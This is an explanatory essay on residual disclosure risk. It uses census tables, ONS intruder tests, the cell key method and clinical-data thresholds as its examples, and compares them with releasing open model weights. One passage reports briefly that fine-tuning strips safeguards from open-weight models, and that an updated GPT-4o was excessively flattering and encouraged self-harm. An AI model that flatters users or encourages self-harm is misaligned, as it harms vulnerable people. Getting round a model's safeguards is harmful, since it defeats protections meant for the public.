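# Acceptable residual risk when releasing model weights or training data

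## Why every useful release leaves some risk

Residual risk is the chance and size of the harm that remain after an organisation has applied all its protections to something it publishes. National statistical agencies, which run censuses and surveys, have dealt with it for decades. They promise confidentiality to respondents, but they must also publish figures detailed enough to be useful. Before publishing data, they apply methods called disclosure control to reduce the risk of exposing someone. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision. When a company publishes a trained model, or a research group publishes training data, some chance of harm remains, and someone has to judge whether it is small enough.

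*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for producers of official statistics in the UK, starts from the premise that the risk of disclosure "cannot be fully eliminated". Its goal is to make that risk acceptably low while keeping the data useful.

### A village in a table

Suppose a census office publishes this table of the 64 working adults in a village.

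| Occupation | 16–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work | 9 | 14 | 8 | 31 |
| Building trades | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Shop work | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Teaching | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 27 | 16 | 64 |

Most of these cells are harmless. Knowing that 14 farm workers are between 35 and 54 reveals little about any one of them. But the 1 in the teaching row identifies a person, because everyone in the village knows who the older teacher is (call her Anna) and can tell which cell counts her. This is identity disclosure, which the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the association of a respondent's identity with a published record that contains confidential information.

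Anna's neighbours have learned little about her so far, because they must already have known her age and job to find her in the table. But suppose the office also publishes a table that splits the same groups by whether people have a long-term illness. The row for teachers aged 55 and over has a total of 1, counted under "yes", so the neighbours learn that Anna has a long-term illness. Statisticians call this attribute disclosure, which means that someone uses published data to learn something new about a particular person.

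sdcTools' online chapter *Frequency tables* describes the same route. A count of one in a simple table becomes a row or column total in a more detailed table, where the zeros around it reveal that person's other characteristics. The chapter gives a real example from the 2001 UK census, in which one area had 184 residents, including only one man aged 85 or over. Without disclosure control, anyone living nearby could have learned from another table that he was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

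Attribute disclosure can happen even when a count is greater than one. If all three of the older building workers have a long-term illness, anyone who knows one of them can learn that he has one without working out which record is his. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the Census* gives the starker example of a report that every member of some ethnic group lives in one region, which carries a high risk of attribute disclosure but a low risk of identity disclosure. A count of two is also not much safer than a count of one, since either person can subtract themselves and learn about the other.

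### What each protection costs

The office can protect Anna in several ways, and she is not the only one who will notice the difference.

The office can publish less detail, which is called coarsening. The UK guidance recommends trying this first. If the office merges the two older age bands into "35 and over", the teaching row becomes 0 and 4, which removes the lone 1. But the table then no longer shows that one of the village's four teachers is nearing retirement, which may be what the education authority wanted to know. It also still discloses a little, because readers can tell from the 0 that every teacher in the village is at least 35.

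The office can instead withhold the cell, which is called suppression. Hiding only the 1 doesn't work, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the other two entries, 0 and 3, from the row total of 4. The office also has to hide a second cell in the row, a second cell in Anna's column, and a fourth cell to complete the rectangle. In the table below, "c" marks a withheld value.

| Occupation | 16–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Total |
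|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work | 9 | 14 | 8 | 31 |
| Building trades | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Shop work | 5 | c | c | 13 |
| Teaching | 0 | c | c | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 27 | 16 | 64 |

A reader can now work out only that the number of older teachers is between 0 and 4. Protecting that one unsafe number meant withholding three safe ones, and other tables can lose many more. In an example from the Government Analysis Function's guidance on tables made from administrative records, nine of twelve counts of benefit claimants have to be withheld, after which "little useful information remains". Suppression is also easily undone. If the education ministry separately publishes that the village has three teachers under 55, readers can again work out that there is one older teacher, Anna.

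The remaining option is to change the numbers at random. In one common method, random rounding, the office rounds every count up or down to an adjacent multiple of three. A 1 becomes 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. The average is still 1, since 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1, so the method does not push counts up or down overall. A neighbour who reads "3" cannot tell whether the true count was 1, 5 or anything between. But the office applies the rounding to all the cells, including those that posed no risk. It also rounds the totals separately, so the teaching row might become 0, 3 and 3 with a total of 3. The errors accumulate when a planner adds many small areas together. Some disclosures also remain. In an example from the guidance, one medical practitioner accounts for all 17 events in a cell, and the rounded count of 15 still describes that one practitioner.

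More elaborate kinds of random change also trade accuracy for protection. Some agencies swap records between places before making tables, and the US Census Bureau has used differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the published results.

### The risk-utility trade-off

Utility is how well a release serves its legitimate users. The Centre for Humanitarian Data advises data holders to judge the loss of utility by the uses they intend for the data. It also advises them to measure the loss of information, because nobody can imagine all possible uses.

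*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller and Stokes, 2001) puts risk and utility on a single map that agencies still use. Utility increases from left to right and risk from bottom to top. Publishing nothing is the bottom left corner, with no risk and no utility, and publishing the original data is the top right. Every protected version of the village table is a point in between, and stronger protection, such as wider age bands or rounding to a larger base, generally moves the point down and to the left. The agency draws a horizontal line at the highest risk it will tolerate, its acceptance threshold, and looks for the version with the most utility below that line. Two versions can carry about the same risk but differ a good deal in usefulness, so the choice of protection method matters.

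How much risk to accept is a matter of judgement, which Hundepool and colleagues leave to each agency's standards, policies and guidelines. According to the same handbook's chapter on record-level data, sdcTools' *Microdata*, the acceptable level depends on national culture and the institute's policies, and there is no general agreement on the best way to measure the risk.

An agency cannot reduce the risk to zero and still publish a useful table, partly because a table that tells readers something about a village also tells them something about the villagers, even if it only shifts the odds. The agency also cannot control what people already know. Neighbours remember things, other offices publish tables, and the Government Analysis Function warns that releases that are each safe alone can become revealing when someone combines them, which social media makes easier. An agency can protect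 a file of individual records against nearly all of this by removing enough information, but the Government Analysis Function expects such files to be useful mainly for teaching and training.

The severity of the harm matters as well as its likelihood. The guidance compares two tables for a small area with an equal chance of disclosure, one on treatment for mental health problems and one on the use of local shops. It treats the mental health table as more serious because disclosure would cause far more distress. Agencies can also vary access by audience. Many publish a heavily protected file for everyone and keep a more detailed one for researchers who accept legal conditions, an arrangement known as graded access.

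### Open weights and training data

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program works through a large collection of text, images or other material, called the training dataset, and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit that material. Weights, training data and code are separate, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, and developers who describe a model as "open" have often released only the weights. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, run the model and alter it.

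Such a release can be very useful. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), so open weights give poorer laboratories and countries models they could not have built. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and outside researchers can examine it for flaws.

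They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on new data to adapt the model to a new purpose, such as a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. This usually takes far less data than the original training. The same procedure can remove a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning without noticing. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are weaker still, because a user who holds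 the weights can run the model without them.

When a model refuses a request, the knowledge needed to answer it is usually still in the weights, whereas a properly suppressed count in the village table is absent from what the office published.

Developers also cannot reliably take back a release once others have copied it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could do nothing comparable for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders casual misusers, but a motivated person can get the files from someone who kept them. The same is true of training datasets.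 It is also true of census tables, which is one reason the agencies do so much of their work before publication.

### Revealing a record, or carrying hazardous content

A release can do harm in two ways. It may reveal a person's record, as the village tables revealed Anna's, and a model could do the same if it reproduced private details from its training data. It may also carry hazardous content, meaning information or capability that could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not any person appears in it. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

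The agencies built their methods to stop releases from revealing records. For example, sdcTools tells statisticians to check first whether a data file refers to persons or legal entities. If it does not, the file can be released without protection, and sdcTools gives regional rainfall data as an example. A file of virus genomes would also pass this test.

These methods may not work as well for hazardous content. Honest users of a census table have no interest in Anna as an individual, so the census office can blur her details and still give them most of what they need. But in a model that is good at biology, the ability a vaccine researcher wants may be the same one that someone else could use to cause harm. The risk is also harder to measure. A census office can run an intruder test, in which it recruits people to attack a draft release and checks their guesses against the true records.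 No comparable records show whether a model would have helped some unknown person build a weapon, since that also depends on the person's skill, equipment and whatever else is available to them.

In the AI debate, that last dependence is called marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models, data and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set it out as a framework for judging open models, but how much it should count in release decisions is still disputed. The statisticians' definition of disclosure uses a similar baseline, since it covers only what the reader of the data "did not know already". That baseline is fairly easy to guess for Anna's neighbours, but for an AI model it requires a comparison with every other tool a malicious user could use. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026),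 most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically.

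## The UK census and its intruder tests

Before the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published detailed tables from the 2011 census of England and Wales, it asked 18 people to try to identify individuals in them. ONS staff believed no other national agency had done this with real census data. Agencies had mostly argued from theory that a table was safe or unsafe, and a lawsuit over abortion statistics had just shown how such an argument could fail in court.

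### The abortion statistics case

In Britain, doctors may carry out an abortion after 24 weeks if there is a substantial risk that the child would be seriously handicapped. The official statistics for years up to 2002 counted these late abortions by foetal abnormality, even where the count was one or two. The Department of Health then took over publication from ONS and cut the detail. When the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, asked in 2005 for the 2003 figures in the old form, the department refused. That summer ONS issued guidance that treated counts below ten as unsafe for such a sensitive subject, and the department suppressed those counts.

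Two incidents had alarmed the department. After the 2001 figures showed a late abortion for cleft lip or palate, a member of the clergy asked the police to investigate. A police press release revealed the region, and a local newspaper reported the town. A doctor's name eventually became public, and he suffered a campaign of abuse. The department's witnesses later accepted that nobody knew whether someone had worked out his identity by elimination or leaked it. In the other incident, a journalist thought she had found the nine-year-old girl behind a count of one in the 2000 figures. The department checked its records and found that the patient was 19.

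The Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection and freedom of information in the UK, ordered the department to release the figures. A tribunal agreed, and the department appealed to the High Court. The department's lawyer argued that the consequences for an exposed patient would be so "ghastly" that the department should take no risk without a compelling reason. The Commissioner's lawyer replied that this would turn a balancing exercise into a rule of zero risk.

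In *Department of Health v Information Commissioner* (2011), the judge, Cranston, ruled against the department. The tribunal had accepted that exposure would devastate a patient but found the chance of it extremely remote, and Cranston saw no legal error in how the tribunal weighed the two. The figures were national and covered 14.1 million women of childbearing age. No witness could point to public information that would link a count to a patient, or to a past case of anyone being identifiable from the published statistics. The tribunal had also concluded that the limit of ten was the department's "comfort threshold" and did not come from statistics.

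Cranston held that estimating the risk was only partly a job for statisticians. The risk also depended on how hard journalists and campaigners would look and what else they could find, and the tribunal could judge this as well as any expert. He could overturn the tribunal only if it had made a legal error, so he did not decide whether ten is a sensible threshold in general. But ONS's own methodologists took the case as a warning. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) argues that the department's lack of practical evidence was key to its defeat.

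### The motivated intruder

In 2012 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a code of practice on anonymisation. It cited the abortion case and recommended that organisations test their data against a "motivated intruder", an imagined person who takes all reasonable steps to identify someone in the data. This intruder is reasonably competent but starts without prior knowledge and has no specialist hacking skills or equipment.

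The idea is now a requirement in the ICO's current guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after a 2025 change in the law. The ICO assumes that the intruder can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will ask around or even advertise for anyone with information. It now lists generative AI chatbots among the intruder's possible tools. For valuable data, such as financial records, it tells organisations to consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

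The standard allows some risk. An organisation has to consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, but can ignore hypothetical ones. If a reader correctly guesses who a figure refers to but could not have been reasonably certain, the ICO does not treat that as a disclosure of personal data. This is very important for noise infusion, which protects data by making random changes to it, because the changes leave readers unsure even when they guess correctly.

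The ICO also expects organisations to repeat the assessment. In one of its examples, a public authority answers a researcher's request for statistics about a small programme three years running, then refuses in the fourth year because the programme has shrunk, a high-profile event has given people a motive to look for participants, and the press has published more about them. Refusing protects the new statistics, but the three earlier sets have already been released.

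### Sufficient uncertainty

The 2011 census standard also relied on doubt. The government had promised to publish no statistics that would identify a person "with a high degree of confidence". The Registrars General, the officials responsible for the UK's censuses, agreed to allow counts of one in tables, which they had not permitted in 2001, provided there was "sufficient uncertainty" about whether a small count was real. They were more concerned about attribute disclosure, where a reader learns something new about a person, than about people merely recognising each other.

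Nobody defined "sufficient" numerically. Tudor and colleagues took it to mean that, at a minimum, most claims to have identified someone should be wrong.

ONS created this doubt mainly through targeted record swapping, a method it adapted from *Data Swapping For Protecting Census Tables* by Shlomo, Tudor and Groom. Before making any tables, ONS looked for households that stood out and swapped their locations with those of similar households elsewhere. Suppose Anna, the only older teacher in the village from the earlier example, lives alone. ONS might swap her record with that of a nurse of about the same age who lives alone in a nearby village. The table for Anna's village would then include an older nurse who doesn't live there, and the other village would appear to have an older teacher. The totals for the district would stay the same.

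ONS swapped only a small proportion of households in 2011, so many counts of one were real. Swapping protected people because readers could not tell which counts were real. This kind of protection works only if readers have no way to check. Anna's neighbours cannot look at her census form, but someone who gets dangerous technical instructions from an AI model may be able to try them and see whether they work.

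### Eighteen intruders and 89 tables

Tudor and colleagues wanted to know how much doubt the swapping had created. The data were unpublished and anyone who saw them needed security clearance, so the researchers could not use hackers or students. They instead recruited "friendly intruders" within ONS, from administrative officers to directors, including one external contractor. Only two of the intruders had significant experience of disclosure control.

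Each intruder received 89 tables for an area of their choice, usually somewhere they knew. The team had picked the riskiest kinds of table and applied the planned protections. Some tables covered output areas, the smallest census areas, with at least 100 residents. Others gave more detail about larger areas of at least 5,000 residents. The intruders had a 20-minute briefing, a guide to finding people online, and about three and a half hours. They used two laptops, one holding the census tables and the other connected to the internet, and could spend up to £50 on websites that sell personal details. The team suggested trying to find themselves, people they knew, or strangers they could trace through public information, but they could try anything else.

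For every claim, an intruder wrote down a name and address, the table cell, and how confident they were. The team then found the record behind that cell in the protected database, used its form number to call up the scanned census form, and checked whether the name and address matched.

The 18 intruders made more than 50 claims. Two people made none and nobody made more than eight.

| Claims | Share correct |
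|---|---|
| Confidence 0–19% | 0% |
| Confidence 20–39% | 11% |
| Confidence 40–59% | 38% |
| Confidence 60–79% | 67% |
| Confidence 80–100% | 47% |
| About a neighbour | 36% |
| About the intruder or their family | 61% |
| In output areas | 45% |
| In the larger areas | 50% |

About 94% of the claims concerned output areas, so the figure for larger areas is based on only a few claims. Weighting the two figures by their share of claims gives an overall success rate of about 45%. The tables narrowly met the minimum standard that most claims should be wrong.

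Intruders' confidence was a rather poor guide to whether they were right. Those who were "very confident" were wrong more often than not, while those who were "fairly sure", at 60–79%, were right two times out of three, about as often as they expected. Tudor and colleagues suspected that the lower accuracy among the most confident intruders came from small numbers, which seems likely. They judged uncertainty by the share of all claims that were correct. If they had required most claims to be wrong at every level of confidence, the tables would have failed at 60–79%.

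Swapping was only one reason for the errors. ONS had statistically filled in records for some people who had not returned a form, and respondents and coders had made mistakes. Intruders misread tables or forgot what they had written on their own forms, and several who thought they had found themselves were wrong. About a tenth of the claims were that the intruder had spotted a swap, and a third of those were right.

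Almost every claim was about someone the intruder knew. Only one came from linking public information to a table, and it was wrong. Very few intruders learned anything new about the person they had found, and some of what they thought they had learned was false. Claims that used tables on sensitive subjects such as health or disability succeeded even less often, which Tudor and colleagues put down to the way ONS had targeted its swapping. They withheld the figures to protect the intruders' confidentiality.

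ONS could use the results as evidence if someone challenged its decisions, and the ICO endorsed the work as showing that the risk was manageable. The results also affected the tables. Intruders had relied heavily on tables that combined sex and age with industry, marital status or economic activity, and the three most used tables had above-average success rates. In its final review of table design, ONS gave priority to the tables that seemed most vulnerable. It had also hoped to compare several rates of swapping, but that was too much work, so ONS could not learn from the test whether slightly more or less swapping would have been better.

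### What the test left out

Recruiting ONS staff had mixed effects. They understood census tables better than most of the public, which probably made their claims better than average. But they were doing a colleague a favour on a working day, and some had at first said they were too busy. None brought extra material, although the team had encouraged it. A journalist pursuing a story would try harder. In an earlier test of reoffending data at the Ministry of Justice, the recruits were students, chosen partly because they might attack the data in unorthodox ways. They matched an offender named on a local news site to the data, and the ministry made the data coarser before releasing it.

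The test also limited the intruders' time and tools, and they had to carry figures between two laptops. Once census tables are public, an intruder can spend weeks on them and copy figures straight into a search engine. The test covered only a few areas, though these included urban, suburban and semi-rural ones.

The selection of tables is a more serious weakness. Where ONS planned several similar tables, the team usually made only one or two, which gave the intruders fewer chances to compare tables. The reassuring result on attribute disclosure, the Registrars General's main concern, is therefore the least reliable part of the test. Tudor and colleagues also admitted that some intruders may have stopped looking once they had recognised somebody.

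The strict scoring favoured ONS. Suppose an intruder points to a count of one and names Anna, but the record behind it belongs to someone ONS swapped in who matches her on everything in that table. The team scored this as wrong, even though what the table appears to reveal about Anna is true. They argued that anything further the intruder inferred from other tables would probably be false. That is reasonable, but the 45% figure therefore understates how often an intruder would have believed something true.

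Of the more than 50 claims, 45% (over 20) were correct, which Tudor and colleagues regarded as tolerable. They contrasted their test with penetration testing in computer security, where a single successful break-in usually counts as failure. The result was close to perfect under the ICO's 2012 definition, which assumes an intruder without prior knowledge. It was less good for somebody worried about relatives or neighbours, since more than a third of the claims about neighbours were correct. The test was also too small to provide much information about rare events, such as a stranger identifying one person in a million.

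### Tables made to order

For the 2021 census, ONS wanted to let people design their own tables. Users of the 2011 results had found the fixed tables frustrating and slow to arrive. In March 2023 ONS launched an online tool called "Create a custom dataset", which lets users request combinations of variables and checks each request automatically.

Such a tool makes it much easier to request two almost identical tables and subtract one from the other, which statisticians call differencing. If one table counts residents aged 55 and over and another counts those aged 56 and over, the difference is the number aged exactly 55, which may be one person. Swapping alone gives limited protection against this, so ONS added two more layers.

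ONS kept record swapping as the base of its protection for the 2021 census. It changed the recorded location of between 7% and 10% of households, as it explained in *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023). It tried to swap every household that was unique or rare on certain characteristics, preferably with another such household, because one swap then protected both. Ordinary households sometimes served as matches, so any household might have been swapped. Fewer than 1% of swaps crossed a district boundary.

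The next layer, the cell key method, makes small changes to the counts in each table. It works like this:

1. ONS gives each person's record a random whole number from 0 to 255, called a record key, which never changes.
2. When someone requests a table, the software counts the people in each cell and adds up their record keys. It divides the sum by 256 and keeps the remainder, which is the cell key.
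3. It looks up the count and the cell key together in a fixed table of adjustments. Most entries are 0, but some are +1, −1 or larger.
4. It adds the adjustment to the count and releases the result.

Suppose the village's three building workers aged 55 and over have record keys 84, 212 and 31. The keys add up to 327, and dividing by 256 leaves a remainder of 71, which is the cell key. If the adjustment for a count of 3 with cell key 71 is +1, the table shows 4. Someone then requests the same table for people aged 56 and over, which drops the man with key 31. The other two keys add up to 296, so the cell key is 40. If the adjustment for a count of 2 with cell key 40 is 0, the table shows 2. Subtracting the second count from the first gives two workers aged 55, although there is only one.

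The adjustment depends only on who is in the cell, so a cell containing the same three men always shows a 4, in any table and however often someone requests it. If the software added new random noise each time, a user could repeat the request and average out the noise.

The method also changes some zeros to ones or twos, so a count of one may not represent a real person. It keeps impossible combinations, such as economically active toddlers, at zero, and it lowers an equal number of small counts to keep the population total steady.

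In a typical table the method changes about 14% of counts. ONS's *Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2021) includes a formula for how well a given rate protects against differencing, which means subtracting one count from another. If each count independently has a 14% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of the two counts in a subtraction changes is 1 − (1 − 0.14)² ≈ 26%. About three subtractions in four would therefore give the exact difference in the swapped data. The protection is stronger than this figure suggests, because ONS changes small counts more often than large ones, and an exact difference may still point to a household that lives somewhere else.

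ONS knew that an intruder could sometimes detect the noise and remove it. The noise makes totals disagree, which shows where counts were changed, and a very small table has few changes to find. For example, a two-by-two table has nine counts including its totals, and at a 10% rate fewer than one of them would change on average. Fully protecting such tables would have required so much noise that all the others became less accurate. ONS decided that the chance of removing the noise "should be low but need not be zero", because tiny tables contain little detail, swapping protects the underlying records, and the attack had required sustained effort from a disclosure specialist in ONS's own trials.

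The stable keys are less suitable for statistics that come out every year. If nobody in a cell changes, neither does its adjustment, so any change in the published figure from one year to the next must be real. *Statistical Disclosure Control update and Differential Privacy suitability assessment* (2024) describes ONS's plans for yearly population statistics from administrative records. ONS considered issuing new keys for each period. It also decided against strict differential privacy, which works best when an agency knows all its outputs in advance. ONS expected researchers to keep asking new questions of the same data.

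### Rules for each area

The last layer is a set of automatic checks on each requested table. At least 40% of its cells must be above zero. At least 20 people must fall outside the most common category of each variable, and the table must average at least one person per cell. A request can combine up to four variables for small areas and five for larger ones. Further rules limit tables that consist mostly of zeros and ones, rows or columns with small totals, and apparent attribute disclosures.

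The village table from earlier would satisfy the rules whose limits are public. Eleven of its twelve inner cells are above zero, 33 of the 64 adults work outside farming, and the cells hold more than five people on average. It might still fail because it has only four teachers, and ONS keeps the minimum for row and column totals secret.

In earlier censuses, ONS released a table either for every area or for none. A table of detailed ethnic groups could be withheld for a large city, where it was safe, because it was risky in the countryside. In 2021 ONS used what it calls the "patchwork" approach, in which software checked each area separately and released the table for those that passed.

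The software also checks each request without considering earlier requests by any user. ONS explained in *Census outputs and Statistical Disclosure Control* (2023) that tracking them would have been technically difficult, and that early users would have used up detail that later ones needed. But ONS acknowledged that the availability of similar data affects the risk. It relies on swapping, noise and the limits on detail to keep the combined risk low, and does not calculate it.

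The rules remove the most detail about small minorities, who are also the people most in need of protection. A user who wants data on one religion or ethnic group has to request every group in the classification, and the small counts among them often make the whole table fail. ONS left some very detailed classifications out of the tool and provides separate tables for small populations. It also planned to keep data on sexual orientation and gender identity out of the tool for small areas.

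### What ONS keeps secret

In 2011 ONS kept nearly all its settings private and counted some of that secrecy as protection. For 2021 it reviewed each setting, aiming to withhold only what would help an intruder and publish the rest so that users could understand the data and outsiders could challenge the methods.

| Published | Kept secret |
|---|---|
| How swapping works, and a range for its rate | The exact rate, and what makes a household risky |
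| How the cell key method works, and its overall rate | The rate for small, medium and large counts, and the largest possible change |
| Most of the automatic rules and their limits | The limits for small row and column totals and for attribute disclosures |
| | Which rule a rejected table failed |

ONS keeps each of these details secret for a different reason. If people knew what made a household risky, they would also know which households ONS had probably left in place, and could trust the counts for those. An intruder who knew the exact swapping rate could put a number on their confidence. If the rate were 8%, for example, they might take every apparent disclosure to be 92% certain, although that figure would be far too high for unusual households. Knowing the largest possible change to a count would help someone work out the true count. Telling a user why a table failed would reveal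 something about the data that ONS had refused to release.

Other settings were not worth hiding, because anyone who requested enough tables could estimate the overall rate of noise or notice that no table had more than a certain share of zeros. ONS preferred to publish these settings itself, so that nobody could discover them and claim to have broken the protection.

The cell key method is more open than swapping. ONS has released software for it, with full instructions, and the protection holds as long as the keys and original counts stay private. In its guide, ONS warns users to delete the columns containing them before publishing a table, since anyone who had them could undo the noise. Swapping depends more on keeping the design secret, so outsiders cannot check whether ONS chose the right households and have to rely on its own tests.

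### The 2021 intruder test

ONS tested its protections again with friendly intruders for the 2021 census. According to ONS's *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023), a set of slides for data users, most intruders were unsuccessful, but the exercise confirmed risks in tables that used detailed categories for small areas. That fits the 2011 results, in which nearly all the claims came from the smallest areas. ONS's public summaries of the 2021 test are much shorter than the account of the 2011 test and omit the number of claims and the share that were correct, so it is hard to tell whether the added noise made the tables safer than in 2011.

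*Comparison of post-tabular statistical disclosure control methods* (ONS, 2024) reports that the intruders' average confidence was 74%, with some claims at 100%, even though they all knew that the tables contained deliberate errors. This complicates a standard based on uncertainty, because readers can feel sure of what they have found in a table even when it is uncertain. A false belief about a neighbour's health or religion can still do harm, and people who think they can see themselves in a table may lose trust in the census.

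For this reason ONS still sees a place for the cruder 10-5 rule, which suppresses every count below ten and rounds the rest to the nearest five. In a comparison using a sample from the 2011 census, the rule changed more than 80% of the counts in a five-variable table and added about ten times as much total noise as the cell key method without a threshold. ONS generally recommends the cell key method, but accepts that the 10-5 rule may be better for particularly sensitive data because it leaves no small counts to recognise. The tribunal in the abortion case had dismissed a threshold of ten as a matter of the department's comfort. ONS's later reasoning justifies such a threshold better, though the justification is still based more on how people react to a small number than on the chance that the number is true.

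## Numerical risk limits for sharing health data

Two drug regulators, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada, publish reports of clinical trials and encourage companies to keep the risk that somebody correctly identifies a given patient to 0.09, or about one chance in 11. US health-privacy law requires a similar judgement but lets an expert choose the number. The "sufficient uncertainty" that protected people in the 2011 census was not defined by a number.

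### "Very small" risk in US law

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US law on medical records, lets hospitals and insurers share data much more freely once they have de-identified it. They can either remove 18 kinds of detail, such as names and most dates, or use expert determination. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019), the second option requires someone who knows the accepted statistical methods to determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis.

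The US health department's guidance gives "no explicit numerical level" for how small the risk of re-identification must be, as the law firm Hunton quotes in *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. The expert assessing the data therefore sets the level for each dataset, as the Network for Public Health Law (2020) explains. This lets the expert be stricter with a public file than with one for a single hospital, but two competent experts could disagree about the same file and both comply with the rule.

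A determination has no expiry date, although the department warns that changes in technology may require a new one. Some experts set a time limit on their determinations.

### Where 0.09 comes from

EMA's Policy 0070 covers the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine in the EU. The reports are mostly summary tables, but they also describe individual patients, such as those who had serious side effects. A patient's age, sex, country, medical history and dates of treatment may be enough to identify them without a name. The company has to anonymise the report before EMA publishes it.

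EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* calls 0.09 a "conservative level" and advises companies to use it, though they can choose another figure if they justify it. The current version dates from May 2025, and EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* (2025) lists no change to the figure. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also apply to Health Canada's scheme, encourage the same 9% threshold. On the form, the company enters the risk before anonymisation, its target risk, and the residual risk afterwards, which should be no higher than the target.

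The 0.09 limit is the rounded probability of picking the right patient at random from a group of 11. This assumes that all 11 look the same on every characteristic an attacker could know, and that the attacker knows the target is one of them. (Because 1/11 is 0.0909, applying the limit literally would require 12 patients.) A minimum of 11 was already a familiar convention in health statistics. For example, the US agency that runs Medicare withholds counts of ten or fewer.

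EMA justified its recommended limit of 0.09 by citing a 2015 report from the US Institute of Medicine and "available precedents" for public releases of health data. It did not estimate how much harm patients would suffer at that limit, or how much useful detail researchers would lose compared with a limit of 0.2 or 0.05. It tells companies to consider how badly a disclosure would invade patients' privacy, but recommends the same limit for eye drops and psychiatric drugs.

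Other institutions use different conventions. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, tells researchers in *Applying statistical disclosure control* to remove counts of seven or fewer, so the smallest count left is eight, which corresponds to a risk of 0.125. The tribunal in the abortion case might have called 11 a "comfort threshold" too. But a shared convention at least makes companies' reports comparable and stops each company from choosing a limit to suit its own data.

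### Attempt and success

The usual calculation splits the risk into two parts:

probability of re-identification = probability of an attempt × probability of success given an attempt

When a company releases a report publicly, a cautious approach is to assume that someone will try to re-identify a person in it, because anyone can download the report and the company cannot control what they do with it. The risk is then the probability that the attempt succeeds, which is 1 divided by the number of people in the data who share the same identifying details. EMA thinks the most likely attacker is someone who wants to show that re-identification is possible.

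The probability that someone attempts re-identification can be lower when only vetted researchers have access. Suppose a company estimates a 0.3 chance that someone in a research team will try to identify a patient. For a patient in a group of five, the risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is below the limit. If the company published the same data openly, the risk would be 0.2, more than twice the limit. This gives graded access a numerical basis, but only if 0.3 is a meaningful estimate.

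The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, doubts that anyone can estimate such a figure well. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), it cautions against relying on a "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to assess and can change, and people can identify others by accident. It accepts that companies can weigh what an attacker would gain against the cost and risk of trying. It supports using contracts only as a complement to technical protection.

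The draft also requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant in reality", without giving a number. A 9% chance of exposing a particular patient is hard to call insignificant unless an attempt is also unlikely. So a company defending 0.09 under this test would probably have to rely on the estimated likelihood of an attempt, which is the part of the calculation that the EDPB trusts least.

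### Maximum and average risk

A company also has to turn the risks of many patients into one figure for the file. Take a file of 36 patients who fall into three groups:

| Patients who look alike | Risk for each patient |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

The maximum risk is 0.20, so the file fails. To get the average, add up the risks of all 36 patients and divide by 36:

(5 × 1/5 + 11 × 1/11 + 20 × 1/20) ÷ 36 = 3/36 ≈ 0.083

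The file passes by this measure. Each group adds 1 to the sum, whatever its size, so the average risk is the number of groups divided by the number of patients. A large file can therefore easily have a low average risk even when one person is exposed. If 1,000 patients are in groups of 20 and one more patient is unique, the average is 51/1,001, or about 0.05, even though anyone who knows the unique patient's characteristics can find them with certainty.

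EMA recommends using the maximum risk for public releases. One attacker it describes wants to embarrass the data holder and doesn't care which patient they identify, so they will look for the one who is easiest to identify. The EDPB likewise treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. The company in the example could merge the groups of five and 11, perhaps by using wider age bands. This would lower the maximum risk to 1/16, or 0.06, but all 16 patients' records would lose some detail in order to protect the group of five.

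The result also depends on which patients the company counts. EMA's form lets the company measure group sizes within the trial, across similar trials, or across everyone in a geographic area. If three patients look alike within the trial and 40 look alike across similar trials, the risk is 0.33 by the first count and 0.025 by the second. Using the larger group is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know which trial the target joined, but a colleague who drove the patient to the clinic probably does know.

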